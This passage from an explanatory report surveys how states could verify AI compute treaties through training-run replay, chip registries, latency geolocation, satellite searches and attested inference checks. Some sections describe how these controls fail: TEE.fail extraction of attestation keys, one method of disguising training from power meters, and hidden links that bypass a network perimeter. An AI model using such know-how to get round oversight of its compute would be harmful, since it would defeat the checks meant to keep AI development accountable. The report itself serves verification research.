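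Researchers have since built systems that do much of this, mostly for science rather than treaties. In *SciCheck* (2026), a researcher uses a single hash to commit to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. Random numbers generated after the commitment determine which segments will be checked. The researcher can delete the others, which greatly reduces the storage problem.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method of taking a small fingerprint of the model at every training step and replaying randomly chosen steps. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. For a model at the top of that range, training took at most 19 per cent longer and needed at most 11 per cent more memory. Purely mathematical proofs of training would not require re-running any of it, but they are still too slow to be practical.

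A 19 per cent delay is probably acceptable for a treaty, although Shavit thought developers would accept 1 per cent much more readily than 20. Security is a bigger worry, because the fast version of Liu and Sharma's system relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't forge what it does. That is a lot to assume about an intelligence agency, though it may be reasonable for a scientist who wants a place on a leaderboard. The largest model they tested also has only about one two-hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from 2024.

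### A stricter draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a far more demanding treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Their treaty would stop the development of artificial superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

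The draft sets these limits. The last column shows how quickly the 10,000 chips from the earlier example would reach them.

| Total computation | Rule | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 42 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | 42 minutes to 3 days |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 3 days |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | More than 7 hours |

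The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the draft would ban training at a scale companies had already reached. Scher and colleagues chose it partly to leave room for better algorithms. For a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Either country could therefore block the other's otherwise permitted runs for reasons unrelated to safety.

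The draft would also require each state, within 120 days, to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility it had declared. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Chips in large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move theirs and use them remotely. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and a broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

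The number 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore train models that should have approval, but would need years to train a banned one.

Finally, the draft would require states to prevent research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training outside monitored facilities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative.

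### Which parts are hard to check?

Large data centres and new chips are the easiest to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, and the narrow supply chain makes new chips fairly easy to follow. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, so their own limit of 16 chips looks optimistic.

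It is harder to know what the chips in a declared building are doing. The draft would initially give inspectors continuous access, and if nobody can verify how the chips are being used, the operator would have to switch them off. That would be expensive for the owner, but inspectors could easily check that the chips have no power.

A less intrusive option is to measure the electricity supply. Training on thousands of chips in step makes power use rise and fall rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre whose operator claimed to be running only finished models. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding training they tested, only one worked, and power measurements over a whole day still detected at least 87 per cent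 of the runs that used it. In small experiments, this way of hiding training also needed roughly two to four times as much computation for the same result.

These are good figures for a simple meter, but they come from simulations in which the task was to distinguish training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone can't separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. A meter would be most useful at sites that have promised to run only inference.

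Inference is harder to police than training. Inspectors enforcing a ban on large runs only have to establish that nobody is making a new model, but a ban on dangerous uses would require them to know what people are asking an existing model to do. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be. Military and intelligence sites are another weak point. The draft allows inspectors less physical access there, which may be the only way to get governments to sign, but a government would be most likely to hide something at these sites.

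The research limits are the hardest part to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and rewarding whistleblowers. These measures might well expose a large secret programme, but the drafters admit that a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers could escape notice. Scher's later work on AI research suggests that many useful ideas need very little computing capacity.

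### Is computation the right thing to limit?

Governments worry about what a model can do. The amount of computation used to train it is "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for that, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

One problem is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ next year and about 10²³ in four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

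States could respond by lowering the threshold. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do this immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. But each reduction brings more and smaller runs under the rule, and if progress continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think that might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable, so they want to restrict research. The limit on large runs is the easiest part of their treaty to check, but it keeps its value only as long as states obey the research restrictions, which are the hardest to check.

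This problem affects Daley's agreement less because the agreement aims only to give warning. If the most advanced models continue to come from the largest runs, a threshold near the top will still cover them, even as older capabilities take less compute to reach. Shavit makes a similar point about the runs that society most needs time to adapt to. A warning threshold could therefore be useful for some years without any limits on research. It would need regular revision, and Daley says it can't be permanent.

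Distributed training causes a different problem. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that companies have already trained leading models across several data centres, and that newer methods need much less communication between sites. Rahman concludes that distributed runs could get around the cluster limit in the MIRI draft, and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining financial records and limiting a cluster's total memory as well as its speed.

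Kryś and colleagues reply that spreading a run out does not reduce the computation it needs, and that whoever has the most chips will still have an advantage. This is a good argument for counting chips but a weaker one for looking for large buildings. Distribution also makes little difference to a run the state has declared, because the verifier can re-run segments wherever the training took place.

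Some ways of improving a model may fall outside the count. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. If an agreement counted only the first stage of training, a developer could do a great deal of reinforcement learning without breaking it. An agreement can close that gap by counting reinforcement learning as training, as the MIRI text does. Checking reinforcement learning is harder, because the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to that data beforehand. The developer could commit to the data in stages as they appear, but the verifier would lose the assurance of a plan fixed in advance.

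Drafting can't solve the problem of inference in the same way. Models can do more when they spend longer working on an answer, without any new training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that many small sites running such models might together use as much computation as one very large site, with each too small to notice. Scher and colleagues argue that states should stop training before models become capable enough for this to matter. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by inference alone. Such a judgement goes out of date quickly, and once it is wrong, a treaty that covers only training is no longer enough.

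### Who wants to slow down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to having outside evaluators and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised to do the same. President Trump has refused to slow development. The Associated Press reported at the end of September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

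Evaluators inside American companies could tell the public more about what those companies are doing, but they can't tell Washington what is happening in China, or Beijing what is happening in America. Re-running segments of a training run and accounting for chip-hours could help each government check on the other. These methods would matter most to a government that was willing to slow down but feared that its rival would secretly carry on. They would do much less to persuade a government that wanted to keep its lead or saw no need to slow down.

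Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under it. They expect the political will to develop if leaders come to understand the danger. That may happen, but their argument depends on a view of the risk that many governments do not share, and better verification will not settle that disagreement. They also propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and openness.

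Daley's agreement fits the current American position better because it would not slow anyone down. An administration that rejects limits on AI could still want to know when China starts a very large run. In return, it would have to accept monitoring of American companies, and better tools might make the most difference there. Daley wants records designed so that evidence of compliance can be separated from all other information, and so that the inspected state can check what the inspectors kept. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

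He also suggests that laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists start testing such systems before governments fix their negotiating positions. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An AI version would have to work much faster, but it could begin with separate national exercises before either government had agreed to any limit.

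## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Re-running training segments and accounting for chip-hours only work on chips that the verifier knows about. Suppose a state declares 90,000 AI chips and lets inspectors account for every hour they run, but keeps another 10,000 in a building it never mentions. If the hidden chips are as fast as those in the earlier examples, they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP every month while the declared chips passed every check. Every agreement on compute therefore depends on knowing where the chips are, or at least that few are undeclared.

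Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three tasks: bringing new chips under monitoring, keeping monitored chips within the rules, and finding existing chips outside monitored sites. Most owners would presumably declare their chips when the agreement began, so the search is for chips left undeclared.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could handle the monitored sites and the new chips, because both tasks have a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut. If they can't track new chips, governments can halt production at the few plants able to make them. Hidden data centres have no such fallback, because governments can't cut the power to a building they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten also reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus more on monitored sites than on new or hidden chips.

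Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. They assume that governments carry out the scheme, and don't explain how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. That is a large gap for an agreement between rivals, since a government might help its own companies hide chips.

### From the chip plant to the data centre

TSMC makes the processors for almost all advanced AI chips, using ASML's lithography machines. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a single package, which no other firm can do at a comparable scale. After testing, the chips go to manufacturers that build them into servers, which go to cloud companies and other buyers.

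Because so few firms handle almost every chip, inspectors can compare their records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chip needs six stacks of memory. If the memory firms deliver 6.6 million stacks, enough for 1.1 million chips, but the packaging plant reports making only one million chips, inspectors should ask where the other 600,000 stacks went. There may be an innocent explanation, such as stacks being stored in a warehouse, but a plant would need its suppliers' help to hide a large batch of chips.

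The count covers only the plants that inspectors can see. An agreement with China would need access to Chinese chip plants too. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any plant that inspectors can't track must stop production. They consider a secret plant for the most advanced chips infeasible today, because it would have to be so large and complex. Chips are harder to track after packaging, when they pass to many server makers, distributors and customers.

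### Registries and inspections

A chip registry is a list of every chip's serial number, owner and site. Owners update it whenever a chip moves or breaks. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips against the list and install cameras to show that none leave. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out, states could start doing this immediately, because it requires access to buildings but no new technology.

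Inspectors can check a random sample of chips, as they can with training segments, but sampling won't reveal chips that are missing from the registry. The registry can start from factory records for new chips, but for older ones it depends on sales records and owners' declarations.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests monitoring both chips and secret data centres but recommends concentrating on chips, partly because developers can increasingly spread a training run across many sites.

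### Locating a chip by signal delay

Inspectors may also be able to check a chip's location without visiting it.

1. The manufacturer stores a private key in the chip. This is a secret number that lets the chip sign messages in a way that nobody without the key can imitate.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, so that the chip can't prepare its answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it.
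4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

150 × t kilometres away.

If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 750 kilometres away. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres away, because a signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back.

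Real signals are slower than this because they travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and seldom in a straight line. The chip also takes time to sign its answer. These delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one might come from China or from a congested network in Singapore.

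The delays also limit the precision. Each unexplained millisecond can increase the radius in which the chip could be by as much as 150 kilometres. That is often precise enough to tell one country from another, which is what export controls need, but not to tell a declared data centre from a warehouse across town. Verifying a treaty that covers chips inside China and the United States would often require that distinction, so it would still need inspectors.

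*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies protecting the private key as the main security issue, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A chip that stays offline doesn't respond, so inspectors would have a reason to investigate but wouldn't know where to look. The method's advantage is that it reveals little, since nobody enters the building and the server may learn only the chip's general location.

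### Chip tracking in American law and in Nvidia's software

The United States may soon require some form of tracking for the chips it exports. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept inspections of facilities, statements by companies or location signals from the chips themselves. These methods differ greatly in strength, and a company's own statement is weak evidence if the worry is that the company is lying.

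The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had approved adding it to the annual defence bill, and that the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed had agreed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

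People disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Its members include Nvidia, the American designer of the H100. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. He has nothing in writing and wants the Act to pass, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

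Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data-centre operators monitor their Nvidia chips, is better evidence. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. These customers could then verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by American officials. According to *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, the software estimates the chips' location from their operating data and from network delays.

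Customers install Fleet Intelligence on their own machines. In a technical description, Nvidia writes that chips from its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can provide signed evidence that they are genuine and that nobody has tampered with their configuration. Fleet Intelligence does not offer this check for the older generation that includes the H100. Evidence of a chip's identity doesn't show where the chip is, and the description doesn't explain how the software would stop a dishonest customer from falsifying the location.

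The software covers a little over 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in one worldwide count. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. So far, the company has shown that it can monitor customers who cooperate, but monitoring a government that is trying to hide chips would be much harder.

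### What the smuggling cases show

American prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of arranging to send about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to the iXBT report. At roughly $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the earlier figure for a cluster of 16, that sum would buy about 80,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. The estimate is rough because servers contain other expensive parts and the chips may be of different types, but the alleged scheme was clearly large enough to matter for an agreement on training.

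In another case, the news agency Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia's Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, as the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET recounts in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte could identify the first buyer from its records once journalists had found the servers, but the records hadn't shown that the servers had moved. Regular location checks might have detected the move, because a chip in Shanghai couldn't respond to a verification server in Malaysia quickly enough to pass.

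ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli news report, describes a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found location signals to be the most efficient and economical method. According to the news report, the signals reveal smuggling only after it has happened and give nobody a way to disable the chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in early 2027, under which a chip would not run without a valid licence.

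A licence requirement would turn a tool for checking into a tool for enforcement, and Nvidia is likely to resist it. The company has said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Unlike a backdoor, a licence requirement need not be secret, but it would still give the licence issuer power over another country's computers. For tools of this kind, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

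Tracking also can't show who is using a chip. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in other countries, so the chips they use may be where the registry lists them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, partly to stop this. An agreement on training would need checks on the computation itself to address such renting.

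### How much can outsiders find?

The research organisation Epoch AI uses public sources to look for large AI data centres. It finds candidates in published material, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has located facilities holding about three million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

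It is evidently much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Others could find more than Epoch did, because Epoch looked only for large sites and has no spies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, though this is a guess. That many chips working together could still, in principle, finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

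Satellites can help find sites that don't appear in public records. The clearest sign of a data centre is its cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts of power and turn nearly all of it into heat, but they fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A small building with a large array of cooling towers therefore stands out.

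Smaller sites look much more ordinary. The following table gives sizes in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does the work of two H100s counts as two. The last column uses the chip speed from the earlier examples.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | 1 month |
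| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also found on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units, on a site that fits in a 12-metre container | About 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. The figure comes from one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The largest of those four used 3.2 megawatts, so the program wasn't tested on any sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and four sites are too few to establish a limit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

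The 10-megawatt figure also depends on nobody trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government is trying to, outsiders can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Whistleblowers and spies may be more useful than photographs for finding a site that large, because many people would have to know about it. Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

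### The problem of false alarms

The searchers also have to distinguish a hidden data centre from all the innocent buildings that resemble one. As an illustration, suppose there are 100,000 candidate buildings, and five of them are hidden sites. A test flags all five, but it also flags 1 per cent of the others:

99,995 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false leads.

Only about one in 200 of the flagged buildings is a hidden site. Nearly all the buildings screened contain no hidden site, so even a 1 per cent error rate produces far more false alarms than discoveries. Inspectors visiting ten buildings a week would need about two years to check every flagged building, and the state would probably object to so many fruitless inspections long before then.

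A second test, of electricity use, would cut the false leads on the list to about ten if it also had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first test. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods in this way and describe satellite images and power records as independent.

For small sites, the two tests are probably less independent than that. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have chillers like those of a 1,000-chip data centre and use a lot of electricity around the clock. Both tests would tend to flag these buildings, leaving more than ten false leads. Requiring both tests to flag a building also means missing more of the hidden sites. If each test catches 80 per cent of them and the misses are unrelated, both will flag only 64 per cent.

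### Why detection fails first

If states lower their compute threshold because better algorithms have made smaller training runs dangerous, inspectors will have more sites to monitor and higher costs. They can still watch every chip in those sites and follow new chips from the plant. But a hidden site will need fewer chips to break the rules, so it can be smaller, employ fewer people and resemble many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary American businesses also use about as much electricity as a 0.1-megawatt site.

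Tracking new chips solves part of this problem. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock can't grow. Inspectors then only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began, and those will eventually wear out.

Hidden chips may still become more dangerous before they fail. Suppose that 10 per cent of them fail each year, while the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's treaty proposal cites. After two years, 81 per cent of the chips still work and each training run needs only a ninth of the computation, so the hidden stock can do about seven times as many of these runs as it could at the start.

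Early registration therefore matters, because inspectors may later have to search for any chip that companies sell without tracking. Export tracking could reduce the number of these chips even if no treaty is expected. Thieves could still take chips in transit, though, and with a lower threshold they would need to steal fewer.

### Who has to agree to be checked?

A state can use satellites, read public documents and examine its own companies' sales records without its rival's permission. The United States is well placed to do this because most of the important firms in the supply chain are American or based in friendly countries. Other checks require help. Surveillance aircraft need access to the rival's airspace, electricity records usually have to come from the power company, and inspectors have to enter the building. Location signals are somewhere in between, because a chipmaker can make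 them a condition of sale but the buyer has to keep the chip connected.

A complete registry would reveal where a country's army and intelligence services keep their computers, which would help an enemy choose targets. The country could reduce this risk by making a cryptographic commitment to the whole list and revealing only the entries that inspectors picked at random. It would still have to let inspectors visit the selected sites, including any military ones.

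American politicians in both parties support tracking exported chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that this support grew during a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. The Trump administration had discussed the proposals with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed them when the article appeared in November 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the United States to be tagged so that officials can tell where it goes.

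Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against building tracking features or backdoors into its chips. Their suspicion is understandable, since the American proposals are mainly meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia has published the code of its monitoring program so customers can see what data it collects. That may reassure a cloud company in Malaysia, but a rival government would also worry about the chip itself, because an American company designed it.

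The Chip Security Act would apply only to exported chips, so it would give China no information about the chips in American data centres. A treaty would have to let each country check the other, and support for tagging exports is very little evidence that Congress would let Chinese inspectors count chips in the United States. If Chinese leaders come to see tracking mainly as a way to enforce American export controls, they may also be less willing to accept it as a mutual check.

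Baker and colleagues mention a possible bargain in which China would accept checks on how it uses exported chips in return for access to them. If the United States could verify that use, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries, and American companies could sell more. The bargain looks unlikely for now, because the same defence bill would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

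## Checking data-centre workloads without exposing secrets

Inspectors who know a data centre's address and have counted its chips still don't know what the chips are doing. Suppose states A and B agree to approve models that pass safety tests both states accept, and to let only approved models perform inference in large data centres. B declares a data centre that has 10,000 chips and answers ten million questions a day. A wants to know whether all those answers came from approved models.

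State A's inspectors could check the workloads in state B's data centres by reading the model files, the questions and the answers. B would refuse, because A could copy the models and would learn what B's companies and officials ask them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to have computers do the reading at a site that neither state controls alone.

### Committing to a record without revealing it

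The basic tool is the cryptographic commitment, which is also used in the checks on training runs. A widely used hash function, SHA-256, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to an unknown file. If B gives A the string today and hands over the file next month, A can compute the file's string and confirm that the file hasn't changed.

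Short records need extra protection, because A could guess them. If B commits only to the name of the model that answered a question, and there are 20 approved models, A can hash all 20 names and see which one matches. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

A commitment shows that B hasn't altered a record since making it, but the record may have been false from the start. Harack and colleagues describe two schemes for dealing with this. Both follow the same steps:

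1. Engineers from both states inspect the hardware in B's data centre, and then keep it under continuous monitoring.
2. Equipment in the data centre hashes a record of each computation and sends the hash to A. For inference, the record would contain the question, the answer and the model used. B keeps the record itself.
3. A picks some of the hashes at random.
4. B sends the matching records, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
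5. Computers there check the records against the hashes, re-run the questions on the approved model and apply any secret tests that A has supplied. Both states learn the results, and the computers delete the records.

The list of approved models can be a list of hashes, so B couldn't secretly swap in a retrained version. But companies would then need approval for every small update, which they would probably dislike.

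One scheme relies on security features inside AI chips to make the hashes in step 2 believable, and the other relies on network equipment outside the chips.

### Confidential computing on existing chips

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that keep data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, so the machine owner's software can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it loaded at startup, using a private key as in the location checks. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely what the machine is running. Under the agreement, A and B would choose a program that runs only approved models and hashes every record. A would then compare the hash in B's attestations with the hash of that program.

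Some leading AI chips already have these features, so A and B wouldn't have to wait for new chips. The features have improved quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said their central limitation was that they didn't support work spread over several AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation of chips that also encrypts the links between them. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), customers can now use protected groups of up to eight chips, but the attestation doesn't cover the software that manages the links or the tables that route data across them. A could therefore confirm what each chip was running without being sure how the chips were connected.

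A more serious difficulty is that chip companies designed these features to protect cloud customers from the cloud company's software, and assumed that nobody would tamper with the machine itself. Under an agreement between rivals, the party being checked owns the data centre and could tamper with the machines.

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access places a device between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can extract the keys used for attestation and then run AI work without the protections, including those on Nvidia's chips. B could use such keys to tell A that the agreed program was running when it wasn't.

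In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigation for this because its product isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position. The Hacker News (2026) reported another hardware attack on both companies' features in September 2026. Some research systems built on these features also exclude physical attacks. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), which attests to properties of AI models on H100s, doesn't try to defend against someone who swaps the chips.

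Attackers have tried harder to break confidential computing than any other technology in these proposals, and they have succeeded. The scheme could still work, because Harack and colleagues do not rely on the chips alone and assume that both states watch the hardware. But cameras, seals and guards would then have to provide much of the security.

Confidential computing is safer in the neutral data centre, where both states control physical access to the machines. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a working prototype of the kind of software such a site would need. Two parties who distrust each other lock a list of the code and data they will use, check an attestation that includes the list, and only then submit their material. The prototype doesn't yet verify the identifiers of submitted items cryptographically, so it needs more work before it could handle state secrets.

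### Recording everything that enters and leaves

The network scheme surrounds B's data centre with what Harack and colleagues call a digital perimeter, a boundary that data can't cross unnoticed. Equipment on the cables hashes all the traffic. It would cover the boundary of the building and perhaps of each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, because individual chips exchange too much data for recording all of it to be practical.

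Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the most detailed design for such a device. A question from a customer would pass through it as follows:

1. The data centre's gateway removes the encryption that protected the question on the internet.
2. The device overwrites parts of the message's address label, and adjusts its timing, because B could use either to carry hidden signals.
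3. It hashes the contents, sends the hash to A and passes the question on to the chips.
4. The answer goes through the same treatment on its way out.

The new values in the address label must be random, and neither state can be allowed to choose them, so the device gets them from a coin-flip protocol. In such a protocol, each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them.

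B also worries that the device might send A more than hashes. The design therefore splits the light in the optical fibre to A, so that B receives an identical copy of everything A gets and can check that it contains only the correct hashes. Neither state has to trust a processor supplied by the other, which is useful because nobody can fully inspect a modern processor.

A can check a large service with fairly few re-runs. By the sampling formula used for training runs, checking 3,200 random records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent are false, which in the example is 10,000 a day. If B misreported only 100 answers a day, the same sample would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding one. The scheme is therefore much better at detecting a forbidden model that serves the public than one that a few officials consult.

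B would have to store all the plain records for as long as the agreement required. Services that stream their answers typically send each word or part of a word in its own package, with about 200 bytes of wrapping. A service sending a trillion packages a day would have to store up to 200 terabytes of wrapping daily. It would also have to guard an archive of everything its customers had asked, which would be an attractive target for spies.

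Nobody has yet built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Their design assumes that every cable and every person entering the building is under watch, so a hidden radio link would defeat it. The device is meant to stop B from getting the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it doesn't directly prevent the computation.

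*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a simpler use of the network that needs no hashes, which is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. Sending text answers takes very little capacity, while training spread over many such groups takes much more, so a low limit allows inference and blocks large training runs. However, the limit would not show which model was producing the answers.

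### Re-running an answer

Step 5 depends on getting the same answer twice, which is difficult because chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip keeps four digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes out as 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes out as 1001. The order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model was given the same question 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers.

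Their own method measures whether a difference is small enough to be rounding. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a score, the software adds a random amount to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The random amounts come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. For each token the verifier calculates

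gap = highest total − total of the operator's token.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 8.31 for "river", 8.30 for "stream" and 5.00 for "bank". If B's record has "river", the gap is zero. If it has "stream", the gap is 0.01, which could be due to rounding. If it has "bank", the gap is 3.31, which is too large to be a rounding difference. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is larger than accurate records produce.

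In tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method could tell a model from a compressed copy almost perfectly after 300 tokens. An entirely different model should be easier to detect, since a compressed copy is very similar to the original. The method was worse at detecting a small change in the settings when the verifier used a different type of chip. The tests covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, so they are better evidence of how the method handles careless operators than of how it handles a state trying to deceive.

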